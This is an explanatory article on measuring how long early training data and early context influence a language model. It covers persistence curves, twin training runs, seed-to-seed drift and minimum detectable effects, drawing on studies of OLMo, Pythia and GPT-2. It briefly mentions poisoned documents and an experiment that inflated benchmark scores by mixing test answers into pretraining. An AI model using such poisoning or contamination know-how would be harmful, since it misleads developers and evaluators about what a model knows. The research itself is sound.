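# Measuring how long early training data and early context affect a language model

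## What it means for an early influence to last

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text, and it writes by repeatedly choosing a word from those probabilities. Developers train it on trillions of words in some order, and people later use it for conversations and tasks that also have earlier and later parts. In both cases, researchers want to know whether something near the start still makes a difference much later, and how fast that difference fades. The answer matters to a developer who hopes that carefully chosen text from the first week of a seven-week training run will still have an effect at the end, and to someone who hopes that the effect of a poisoned document will fade.

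### How training proceeds

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data, the settings and the intermediate states. The figures here are for the smaller version, with 7 billion parameters, as *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes its predictions from its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. At each training step it predicts the tokens of one batch of text, about 4 million tokens for Olmo 3, and an algorithm called an optimizer adjusts the weights slightly in a direction that would have improved the predictions. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. Olmo 3's learning rate rises over the first 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0003, then gradually falls to a tenth of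 that, so a batch near the peak can move the weights further than the same batch would at the end.

The loss measures how bad the model's predictions were. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over tokens, and its unit is the nat. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token. Small differences in loss are roughly percentage changes in probability, so a loss lower by 0.04 nats means that the right tokens got about 4 percent more probability.

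Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, write the basic training step as

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η ∇L(θ_{t−1}, B_t)

where θ_t stands for the weights after step t, B_t for the batch, η for the learning rate, and ∇L for the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Optimizers in real use, such as AdamW, add refinements. But the bare formula already shows why nobody can settle the question of early influence from an armchair. Add up all the steps, and the finished weights equal the starting weights minus a long sum of nudges, in which the nudge from an early batch still has its place. Each later nudge, however, depends on where the weights stood at the time. Later training may cancel the early change, and it may also build on it.

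Language models are trained in stages. Olmo 3 was first pretrained, in the longest stage, on 5.93 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and similar text. Midtraining, which *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) places between large-scale pretraining and task-specific post-training, used 100 billion tokens of selected text, much of it mathematics, code and questions with answers. A further 50 billion tokens trained the model to handle long documents. Post-training then turned this base model into an assistant by training it first to imitate example answers, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion tokens, so pretraining accounts for about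 97 percent of the total. "Early" can therefore mean the first thousand steps or, relative to post-training, nearly all of the training.

During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists 21 checkpoints for Olmo 3's first stage, from step 0 to step 1,413,814. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of its data. Changing only the seed produces a somewhat different model, so any claimed effect has to be distinguishable from ordinary variation between runs.

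### Two routes from early input to later behaviour

Early training data can matter later because it changed the model's weights. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and early input matters because it is still in the text the model is reading or has shaped that text. The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once. Olmo 3's window was 8,192 tokens through midtraining and about 65,000 after the long-document stage. The opening context of a conversation, such as a system prompt with the developer's instructions, the first turns, or an agent's first actions, stays in the window unless the conversation outgrows the window or the software removes the opening. Even then, replies that the opening influenced may remain.

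Presence in the window is also a matter of degree. A model processes text in successive layers, and in three out of four layers of Olmo 3, each token draws directly on only the nearest 4,096 tokens. The start of a long conversation can affect the latest words directly only through the remaining layers, or indirectly through the tokens in between.

Training and prompting can produce much the same behaviour. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers gave ten models a belief by training and, separately, by stating it in the prompt. The most effective prompt shifted the models' choices by 6.7 to 21.4 percentage points. On tasks unrelated to the original questionnaire, the prompted belief reproduced the effects of training in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. It would have been hard to tell from the answers alone whether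 the belief came from training or the prompt. Removing text is a better way to distinguish the two. The training had used a counselling scenario, and the trained belief still showed when the researchers removed that scenario, though the shift shrank to between 44 and 88 percent of its original size.

### The persistence curve

An early influence is the difference that an early input makes to a model's later behaviour, compared with the same model without that input. Lesci and colleagues give a formal version for one special case, the memorising of a text x:

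τ = Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞)

The first term is how well the model at checkpoint c predicts x, having trained on x at step g. The second is how well it would have predicted x at the same checkpoint had it never trained on x. The formula covers early influence in general if "how well it predicts x" is replaced with any other behaviour. The second term is hard to measure because a run that included the text can't also show what would have happened without it. The direct solution is a twin run, a training run identical to the first except for one chosen change. This takes a lot of compute for pretraining but often little for a conversation, where the model can be run again with the opening removed or replaced.

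A measure of how long an influence lasts can mislead badly if it doesn't subtract the score of a model that never saw the data. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) added a batch of unfamiliar text to training once, then tracked the share of its tokens that the model predicted correctly. The share dropped quickly and then levelled off at what the paper calls a forgetting baseline, which was higher in larger models. A model that has learned English predicts many tokens correctly even in text it has never seen, and a larger model predicts more of them. Without the score of a model that skipped the batch, we can't tell whether the model still remembered some of the batch or had forgotten it completely. In many of these experiments, the model's perplexity, another expression of the loss, also kept rising after the share of correct tokens had levelled off,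 so whether there was a plateau depended on the measure.

With the subtraction done, one can plot the size of the early influence against the amount of training or text that has come since. This is the persistence curve, and a simple form for it is

E(k) = b + a·exp(−k/c)

Here k is the training or text since the input, a is the part of the effect that fades, c sets how slowly it fades, and b is the level that remains. The fading part halves every 0.69c steps. Imprinting means that b is not zero, so the influence levels off and later input does not remove it. The word comes from the study of animals, where Konrad Lorenz used it for the way a newly hatched duckling comes to follow the first moving object it sees. A Nobel nomination quoted in *A new foundation for the study of bird behaviour* (Birkhead and Schulze-Hagen, 2023) called this attachment irreversible, but *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe,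 2026) describes chicks whose preference weakened after exposure to a second object the next day.

Suppose that some early text raises the rate of a behaviour by 10 percentage points just after training on it, and by 2 points 1,000 steps later. These two measurements can't determine the half-life of the effect, because the decay curve a·exp(−t/c) + b has three unknowns. If the floor b is zero, then 2 = 10·exp(−1000/c), which gives c = 1000/ln 5, or about 621 steps, and a half-life of about 431 steps. Any other floor below 2 points also fits both measurements exactly, but with a different half-life.

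| Assumed floor b (points) | Half-life of the fading part (steps) | Effect at 1,000 steps | Effect at 2,000 steps | Effect at 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 431 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 315 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1.9 | 158 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Two measurements can be consistent both with an influence that is about to vanish and with one that has settled permanently. A third would determine the curve's three unknowns but leave no data to check whether the curve has the right shape. A slow decay that isn't exponential can also look like a plateau over any period that a study can practically cover. Late measurements help most, but they have to be precise because the possible curves differ by only a point or two by then.

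Half-lives measured in steps also can't be compared across runs without conversion. A step of Olmo 3's pretraining covers roughly 16 times as much text as a training step for the small GPT-2 models in the experiment described next, from *Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026).

### Behaviour, trace and content

People who ask whether an early influence lasts may be asking whether the behaviour persists, whether a latent trace persists inside the model, or whether the effect depends on what the early input said. These questions can have different answers in the same experiment.

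Speck and Shepard trained 32 models, eight seeds in each of four conditions. In three conditions, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. The new row contained a passage about a real person, a matching passage about an invented person, or random characters. In the fourth condition, they left the batch unchanged. Runs with the same seed were bitwise identical up to that step. Fifty steps later, the models predicted the passage they had trained on better than models that had received the other passage did, by 0.039 nats for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one. At the end of training, Speck and Shepard detected no difference for either passage.

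The strength of that null result as evidence depends on the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study would find with a stated probability, here 80 percent. For the invented person, the minimum was 0.025 nats, so the study would probably have detected an effect that had stayed at 0.039. It could easily have missed an effect that had levelled off at 0.02, about half its early size. For the real person, the minimum was 0.079 nats, larger than the effect had been at fifty steps, so the null result is little help in judging whether that effect faded.

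In the weights, by contrast, the distance between an altered run and its twin grew from 1.4 at step 249 to about 235 at the end, which is 44 percent of the distance between two runs with different seeds. This persistence curve rises, so the formula cannot fit it with any positive a and c. The early row had a lasting effect on the weights, but the size of that effect did not detectably depend on the row's content. The distance was the same to within 2 percent whether the row held prose or random characters.

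This is why the content-specific effect is measured separately. It is the part that depends on the content of the early input, not just on the fact that something changed. Comparing a model with an untouched twin is not enough to isolate it. In the same study, models scored on a passage they had *never* trained on still differed from their twins at the end, by 0.052 nats and in all eight seeds. Speck and Shepard attribute this to drift shared by the altered runs. If they had compared each model only with its twin, they could have mistaken the drift for memory of the passage.

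A latent trace can also carry some content after the behaviour has gone. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models, which turn audio into text, on German and then switched abruptly to French. Within 4,000 updates, accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9 percent. The models scored 25.4 percent when the part that writes out the text got scrambled input instead of real audio, so by that test they had lost their German. Yet their internal representations of German speech stayed closer to those of a German-only model than a French-only model's did, by 8.3 percent on average late in training, after the curve had flattened. Because these were speech-recognition models, the results may not transfer to language models.

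Much of that trace may have come from early exposure to any Germanic language, not German in particular, because models that had started with English, a related language, showed a trace of 6.3 percent, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Relearning gave better evidence of an effect specific to German. Models with early exposure relearned their lost language 14 percent faster than models without it, and kept an advantage over those that had started with a related language.

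Knowing that a model saw X early and does Y now isn't enough to show that X caused Y. If a model's pretraining opened with a large block of legal text and the finished assistant hedges a great deal, the hedging might have appeared anyway, because of post-training or the random seed. Testing this requires a comparison run without the legal text. Tying the effect to the content requires another run with a different block, such as cookery text, in the same place. Because hedging is behaviour, neither its presence nor its absence shows whether a trace of the legal text survives inside the model.

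Showing that an influence depends on the legal text coming early requires a comparison with the same text placed late. Otherwise, an effect credited to timing may come from the dose, meaning how much of the material the model received. The dose can matter a great deal. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) mixed the answers to test questions into a model's pretraining data. Four repetitions inflated the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 repetitions inflated it by 19.

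## Retraining a model with one early change

A twin run has to match the original in everything except the one chosen change, which is harder than it sounds.

### Making two runs identical

The procedure starts with fixing the seed, but two runs with the same seed can still diverge. Computers round after nearly every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders.

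In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) distinguish determinism, where a computation gives the same result every time on one machine, from reproducibility, where it gives exactly the same result on different hardware. Rounding is only one obstacle to reproducibility. The same seed can produce different random numbers on different chips, and changing the number of machines can change the order of the data. Donaghy and colleagues trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters with software that controls all these sources of variation, which made training somewhat slower. They released a checkpoint for every 100 steps so anyone can rerun a step and check that it matches. They wanted to make training auditable, but a twin run also needs reproducibility.

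The next step is to check that the runs are identical up to the change. Speck and Shepard computed a hash of each model's weights at step 199, one step before they altered the data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. All four runs with a given seed had the same hash, on both machines, and each of the eight seeds had a different hash.

Then the researcher alters the data for one run, preferably by replacing text instead of adding it, so that both runs still train on the same number of tokens. After the change, both runs receive the same data. The researcher tests them at many points, and one test should come before the change, when any difference between the runs would reveal a mistake.

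The measured effect of an early change depends strongly on when it is measured. Speck and Shepard recorded how much the training loss of each altered run differed from its twin's at every step. At step 210, ten steps after the change, the average difference was about 0.00007 nats. By step 300 it was more than 0.01 nats, over 100 times as large, and at the end of the run it was about 0.0015 nats.

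### One passage in a small model

Speck and Shepard trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. The real person in their passages was Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for Ringo Starr on part of the Beatles' 1964 tour, and the invented one was Gizmo Harrington, supposedly the band's session pianist. Each 194-token passage sat in the middle of a 1,024-token row, and the rest of the row was the same in every altered run.

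A passage could have a larger effect because it changes the weights more, regardless of its subject. To rule this out, Speck and Shepard measured how much each passage changed the gradient of the whole batch, and chose two whose changes differed by only 0.14 percent. The random characters changed the gradient by about 10 percent more than either passage.

The measurements for the passage about Harrington are below. The advantage is how much better models trained on this passage predicted it than models trained on the passage about Nicol instead. A dash means Speck and Shepard reported no value.

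| Step | Distance in weights from the twin | Advantage on the passage (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 199 (before the change) | 0 | 0 |
| 249 | 1.4 | 0.039 |
| 299 | 8.7 | – |
| 5,049 | 220 | – |
| 9,535 (end) | 237 | 0.010, not distinguishable from zero |

The early advantage and the advantage for the passage about Nicol both appeared in all eight seeds. About 92 percent of the movement in the weights happened by the middle of training.

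Speck and Shepard's preregistered comparison used a different measure at the end of training and detected no difference between the two passages. They added the test of the advantage on the passage itself afterwards. The early result is consistent enough across seeds that the lack of preregistration probably matters little. Without the added test, the study would have consisted mostly of null results and could easily have left the impression that the models never learned the passage.

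### Choosing the right control

The altered models drifted from their untouched twins even on a passage they had never seen. This is less surprising given that, besides the inserted passage, an altered run received 830 other tokens that its twin did not, and missed the row that they replaced. The effects of the change also spread through the rest of training.

Let A be the passage about Harrington and B the one about Nicol. Write L_A, L_B and L_0 for the loss on passage A of a model that trained on A, a model that trained on B, and the untouched twin. Then, roughly,

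L_0 − L_A = effect of A's content + effect of having been altered

L_0 − L_B = effect of having been altered

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the twin's term and leaves L_B − L_A, the content-specific effect. The right control for a claim about content is therefore a run that received different content in the same place.

This assumes that training on B does nothing for the prediction of A, which can't be quite true. Both passages are about Beatles musicians who auditioned at Abbey Road and later went bankrupt, so a model may learn a little about one from the other. The subtraction removes the benefit of whatever the passages have in common. A control run with random characters in place of B would leave in the benefit of having read English prose about the Beatles. Either control is valid, but the researcher has to decide whether the measurement should include that benefit.

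The untouched twin is still useful for showing how far the whole run has moved, and it may be the right comparison for someone who wants to know what would have happened without a particular document.

### Distance in weights and difference in function

Distance in weights is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated over all 124 million weights. It counts every change, including changes that make no difference to what the model does. The interpolation barrier is an attempt at something more meaningful. Take two finished models, mix their weights in different proportions, and see how badly the mixtures perform. *BUMP* (2026) gives the formula

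barrier = max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

where θ_A and θ_B are now the weights of the two models, λ is the share of the second model in the mixture, and L is the loss. If the barrier is near zero, every mixture works about as well as the originals, and researchers say that the two models lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. Speck and Shepard tested 21 evenly spaced mixtures and measured height above the straight line between the two end losses, which is almost the same thing when those losses are close.

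The measure goes back to Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They copied image classifiers at different points in training and finished training the copies with different data orders. When they made the copies before any training, mixtures of the finished networks did no better than guessing, except for the smallest network. When they waited until 3 percent of the way through training for one network, or 20 percent for a larger one, the barrier between the finished copies was close to zero. By that point, training had determined which basin those networks would end up in.

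In Speck and Shepard's study, the barrier between an altered run and its twin averaged 0.148 nats, only 3.0 percent of the 4.93 nats between untouched runs with different seeds. The same ratio for distance in weights was 44.1 percent. Speck and Shepard conclude that the early row moved the model within its basin but not out of it. The barrier was about the same for both passages and for the random characters.

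The 0.148 nats seem to me to support the conclusion about the basin, but the comparison with seeds is less convincing, because two models can do exactly the same thing and still have weights that are far apart, with a barrier between them. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and the right output equals the input. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give perfect answers, but the weights halfway between them, (0, 0), always output zero.

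Large networks have a similar problem, because reordering their internal units doesn't change their predictions. Runs with different seeds arrange their units differently, which inflates the distance between them. Speck and Shepard therefore treat both the 44.1 percent and the roughly fifteenfold gap between the two percentages as lower bounds. But *BUMP* cites earlier work that removed the barrier between two networks by reordering the units of one to match the other. If that worked here, the 4.93 barrier would shrink and the 3.0 percent would rise, so the gap could turn out larger or smaller than fifteenfold.

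Neither measure shows how the early text affected the model's answers. That requires testing the answers, as Speck and Shepard did with the passage.

The study covers one model size, one collection of training text, one pair of passages and one exposure at one step. The result held across eight seeds, so it doesn't depend on a lucky starting point, but other passages might behave differently. Nicol's full name also appeared four times elsewhere in the training data, so the two passages differ in how familiar their subject was as well as in whether they were true. Step 200 was the first step at the peak learning rate, and the effect of a passage shown at step 20 or step 5,000 might change differently over training.

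### Restarting from a checkpoint

Testing more passages, steps and model sizes mostly takes more money. Speck and Shepard's 32 runs took 9.8 hours each, or about 315 hours in total. The smaller Olmo 3 model has 56 times as many parameters as theirs, and its first training stage used about 2,400 times as much text. Compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters times text, so running that stage once would take more than 100,000 times as much compute as one of their runs.

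Another option, which takes less compute, is to start from a saved checkpoint and retrain only the part of interest. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this. Researchers choose test questions on which the model shows some behaviour, find training documents that might have caused it, change those documents, and repeat that stretch of training. The restart needs the optimizer's saved state as well as the weights, because AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them in each update.

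Nadkarni and colleagues applied the recipe to early checkpoints of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They looked for facts that a model first got right at a particular checkpoint and kept getting right afterward. To test whether the model had learned these facts from the most recent documents, they took the stretch of training data before that checkpoint, replaced every document that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", and retrained for 500 steps (150 for the larger model).

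Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned *either* part suppressed the learning completely, but this meant replacing 17 to 44 percent of all documents. The reverse experiment moved documents about facts the model would soon learn into an earlier stretch. This raised accuracy, but not to 100 percent. Accuracy on the control facts hardly changed in either experiment.

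So a model may fail to learn a fact even when relevant documents are added, and may still learn it when they are removed. For example, replacing the documents found by a keyword search cut the smaller model's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions from the SciQ dataset from 90 to 48 percent, still above the 25 percent it would get by always choosing the most common answer. The model may have already learned some of the relevant information from earlier text, and it may also combine information from several documents.

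Another, more mundane explanation is that the searches were inaccurate. Nadkarni and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge a sample of the documents that the searches had matched to questions. Only 10 to 61 percent, depending on the questions and the search method, contained enough information to answer the question. Many of the "relevant" documents they added or removed were merely on the same topic, and the searches may have missed others that did contain the answer.

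Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated the same stretch of training on the same data, which they attribute to noise from spreading the work across many chips. They therefore ran each condition three to five times. For three sets of multiple-choice questions, they selected only questions that the original run had answered correctly, so that run scored 100 percent by construction. Unaltered reruns scored between 78 and 90 percent. If they had compared the altered runs with the original instead of with these reruns, they would have wrongly attributed a drop of 10 to 22 points to the missing documents.

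The main limitation of these runs for studying persistence is that they stopped at the end of the altered stretch, so they couldn't measure how long the model retained what it learned. Training can instead continue past that point. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes experiments that inserted passages about invented people and things into the training of partly trained models, then tracked what fraction of the improvement remained after further steps.

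### Using a released model as the twin

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, halved the training compute needed for a much larger experiment by using a published run as the unmodified run for comparison. The Allen Institute for AI had published its midtraining run of OLMo 2 1B, including the data order and checkpoints. Banaei and colleagues repeated the whole 50-billion-token stage from the same starting checkpoint, but replaced 0.135 percent of the text with their own documents.

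They had sorted candidate documents into 7,814 pairs of similar length, source and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair went into the training data. This gave them a content-matched control without training another model on different content. They measured how much better the altered model predicted each document than the twin did, then subtracted the gain on the left-out document from the gain on its partner.

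For new documents that the model was trained on once, the effect was 0.0221 nats per token, and the difference favoured the inserted document in 85 percent of pairs. Documents that neither model was trained on also gained 0.0243 nats on average, so comparing the altered model only with its twin would have made the effect look about twice as large. The overestimate would have been greater for arXiv papers, where the papers left out gained 0.0421 nats and the true effect was 0.0232. Most of the inserted text was arXiv papers, so the altered model had presumably become better at predicting papers in general.

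Banaei and colleagues couldn't separate this shift from the effect of hardware differences, since their run and the institute's were not bitwise comparable. Still, two of the institute's runs with different seeds differed by only 0.0001 nats on average on unseen text, so noise is an unlikely explanation for an average shift of 0.0243. A stronger reservation is that they inserted all the documents together, so their figure is an average effect under that joint change, and a document inserted alone might have a different effect. The same reservation applies whenever researchers combine several experiments in one training run, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did with ten.

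The released checkpoints also made it possible to follow the effect over time. At the end of the stage, documents from near its beginning had about as large an effect as documents from near its end. It would be natural to conclude that the model had forgotten nothing. The intermediate checkpoints tell a different story:

| When the document appeared | Effect at its measured peak (nats per token) | Share left at the end | Effect at the end |
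|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | about 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | about 0.018 |

The final column is the product of the two before it. The learning rate fell steadily to zero over the 23,852 updates, so early documents moved the weights more, but their effects also had more training in which to fade. These two tendencies happened to cancel. With a different learning-rate schedule they might not have, so the final checkpoint alone is not enough to measure forgetting. The shares are upper limits, because the first checkpoint after a document came an average of 495 updates later and would have missed the true peak.

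Repetition also increased the effect. Papers that appeared 32 times had an effect of 0.73 nats, about 31 times that of papers that appeared once. After Banaei and colleagues gave both models the same post-training, 89 percent of the average single-exposure effect remained. But the effects on individual pairs changed considerably, with a correlation of only 0.32 between their values before and after post-training.

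## Telling a lasting effect from ordinary variation between runs

A change that shouldn't matter can still make the final model noticeably different, and that difference can be mistaken for a lasting effect of an early text.

### Why nearly identical runs drift apart

Suppose two runs receive the same data in the same order, but their weights differ slightly. Under the basic training step, the difference δ along any one direction changes roughly as

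δ_{t+1} = (1 − ηh) δ_t

where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. Where the loss forms a gentle bowl, the factor 1 − ηh lies between 0 and 1, and the runs come back together. Where the loss curves downward, or curves upward so steeply that ηh exceeds 2, the difference grows. Growth of 1 percent per step would multiply it about 21,000 times in 1,000 steps.

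Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested how small an initial difference can make two training runs diverge. They trained an image classifier twice with all randomness fixed, but in the second run they changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows. After three passes through the training images, one network was 41 percent accurate and the other 31 percent, though both finished at about 90 percent. When they repeated this with a different weight each time, the finished networks varied nearly as much as networks that differed in every usual source of randomness. Across 100 ordinary runs, accuracy had a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 0.26 percentage points, yet two networks gave different answers on 10.7 percent of the images.

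Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, asked when training is most sensitive to disturbances. They copied a small image classifier partway through training, disturbed one copy, and finished training both on identical data. Changing a single weight at the very start produced a loss barrier between the finished networks. The same disturbances had much less effect 0.5 percent of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large disturbances, a tenth the size of the starting weights, produced any barrier. Reordering the units of one network didn't lower the barriers, which suggests that the two networks had learned different functions rather than the same function arranged differently. The simple formula predicted the pace poorly, because neither the barrier nor the distance between the networks' weights grew exponentially.

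Summers and Dinneen had found less difference between the start of training and later stages. Networks that shared their first 50 of 500 passes through the data still varied nearly as much as networks that shared nothing. But after those 50 passes, their runs received different randomness at every step, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed a network only once. A twin run with one early change is closer to Kwok and colleagues' experiment.

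For language models, the sensitive period may come later. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 77 million parameters for 5,000 steps and disturbed copies of it at ten points. A disturbance with a nominal size of 0.00001 at step 2,000 changed the model's top choice for the next token in 35.7 percent of cases after 200 more steps, and changed 16.2 percent of its answers on multiple-choice tests. The loss hardly changed. Many of the changed choices had been near ties, and switching between nearly tied tokens has little effect on the loss. Changed answers can also cancel out in the overall accuracy. On one set of 200 questions about everyday physics, 28 answers changed and accuracy stayed at exactly 56 percent. The same disturbance at step 4,000 changed none of those answers.

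With two other seeds, the most sensitive of the selected checkpoints came at steps 1,500 and 3,500. The learning rate alone predicted the eventual separation better than the score Liu and colleagues had designed to predict sensitivity, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.64. That fits the formula, in which a larger learning rate η lets differences grow faster. But these correlations come from ten checkpoints in one run, and Liu and colleagues followed the copies for at most 2,000 steps, so the results don't show which disturbances would have mattered most by the end of a long training run.

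The effect was much smaller when they continued training OLMo 2 1B. After 1,000 steps, small disturbances had changed about 2.3 percent of its top choices, and 64 percent of its generated texts were still identical. This could be because the model was larger or because it was already well trained. But Kwok and colleagues found that language models with longer pretraining were sometimes more sensitive to small disturbances when they were trained further on a specific task.

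### How drift can pass for imprinting

Suppose a researcher fills the first 1 percent of a model's training with poetry, trains an otherwise identical model without it, and finds that the finished models answer 16 percent of questions differently. The poetry changed the model, and the gap lasted through the rest of training, but this doesn't show that the model imprinted on poetry in particular. Cookery text or a change to a single weight might have produced a gap of the same size.

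Running new seeds helps because most drift pushes behaviour in a different direction with each seed and averages out, while a real effect of poetry should keep its direction. The control run with different content is still needed because drift can also go the same way in every seed, as it did for Speck and Shepard.

Research on "pre-pretraining", in which a model trains briefly on an artificial language before ordinary text, shows how misleading results from one seed can be. A 2025 study reported that pre-pretraining let a 1-billion-parameter model reach the same loss with 33 percent fewer tokens, but that figure came from one run. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) repeated the idea in six natural languages with three seeds per setup. They trained each model for 500 steps on sequences of matching brackets, then for 10,000 steps on natural text.

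The experiments on the smallest models covered 48 combinations of natural language, bracket language and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The early stage helped with all three seeds in 20 combinations, hurt with all three in 6, and had mixed results in the other 22. If each run's gain or loss had been a coip flip, about 6 combinations would have helped with all three seeds, 6 would have hurt with all three, and 36 would have been mixed. So the benefit seems to be real in some setups, but in nearly half of the combinations a single run could have supported either conclusion. One pairing of bracket language and tokenizer helped in all 18 runs, which would be hard to explain by luck even though it was the best of eight pairings.

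The effect looks steadier at a larger scale. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports mostly single runs, because the experiments with 3 billion parameters alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens. It reports two additional seeds only for the setup on which its conclusions most depend. The main benefit kept its direction and approximate size across the three seeds, but a secondary benefit, in retrieving text word for word, appeared with two seeds and reversed with the third.

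### How much finished models vary

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public record of variation between pretraining runs. It added 45 runs to five existing ones from Pythia, a family of open language models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run lasted 143,000 steps. Changing the seed changed both the starting weights and the way documents were combined into batches.

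Average accuracy was similar across seeds, and the main phases of learning came at about the same steps. The models agreed much less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000 to the end. If chance agreement is 25 percent, as it would be with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to about 62 percent of questions. The early peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models all started by choosing the same wrong answers.

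Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on at least one test. Both were among the ten largest models, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. If one in five runs of that size failed this way, a comparison between two single runs would include at least one failure 36 percent of the time. Ten runs are far too few to establish that rate, but they show that such failures are a realistic risk. Statistics of the weights became unusual long before accuracy dropped, but van der Wal and colleagues needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably. Stopping bad runs early would therefore save little compute, at least with this method. A researcher who wants to exclude outliers should set the rule beforehand, because a rule set afterward could be chosen to produce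 a preferred result.

Measures of gender bias varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this more to small and unreliable tests than to real differences in bias, so a large spread doesn't always mean the models are very different.

Holding one source of randomness fixed only slightly reduces the variation between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports results for sets of five models with 300 million parameters each. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. We would expect this if almost any difference is enough to make runs drift apart.

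The results of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, can also vary between runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The three resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, judges a difference between two single runs by comparing it with 2.77 times the standard deviation across runs. The factor is √2 × 1.96, because the difference between two independent runs has √2 times the standard deviation of a single run, and about 95 percent of chance differences fall within 1.96 times that larger standard deviation of zero. The table applies this rule to several measured spreads, including one from *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), which combined repeated runs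 of 16 configurations of small language models.

| Study | Measure | Standard deviation between runs | Gap needed between two single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen | Image classification accuracy | 0.26 points | 0.7 points |
| *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* | Language-model loss | 0.0036 nats | 0.010 nats |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | Language-model loss | 0.0082 nats | 0.023 nats |
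| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Accuracy in Greek | 4.4 points | 12 points |

The figure in the last row is imprecise because three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a measured standard deviation of 4.4 from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 2 to 28.

### The minimum detectable effect

With several seeds, a researcher can subtract the control's result from the altered run's result within each seed and average the differences. The minimum detectable effect is then approximately

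MDE = (t_significance + t_power) × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of those differences, n is the number of seeds, and s/√n is the standard error, the typical error in the average. The two t values come from standard tables and depend on n. An estimate has to lie t_significance standard errors from zero to count as significant. The true effect has to lie a further t_power standard errors out for the estimate to pass that mark with the chosen probability.

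Speck and Shepard's main comparison was between the loss barriers that followed the passages about the invented and the real musician. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.0276 across eight seeds. For a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, the t values are 2.365 and 0.896, so

MDE = (2.365 + 0.896) × 0.0276 / √8 = 0.032

The observed average difference was 0.0068, about a fifth of that. To find how many seeds would detect a true effect of this size, one can turn the formula around. With many seeds, the t values approach 1.96 and 0.84, which gives

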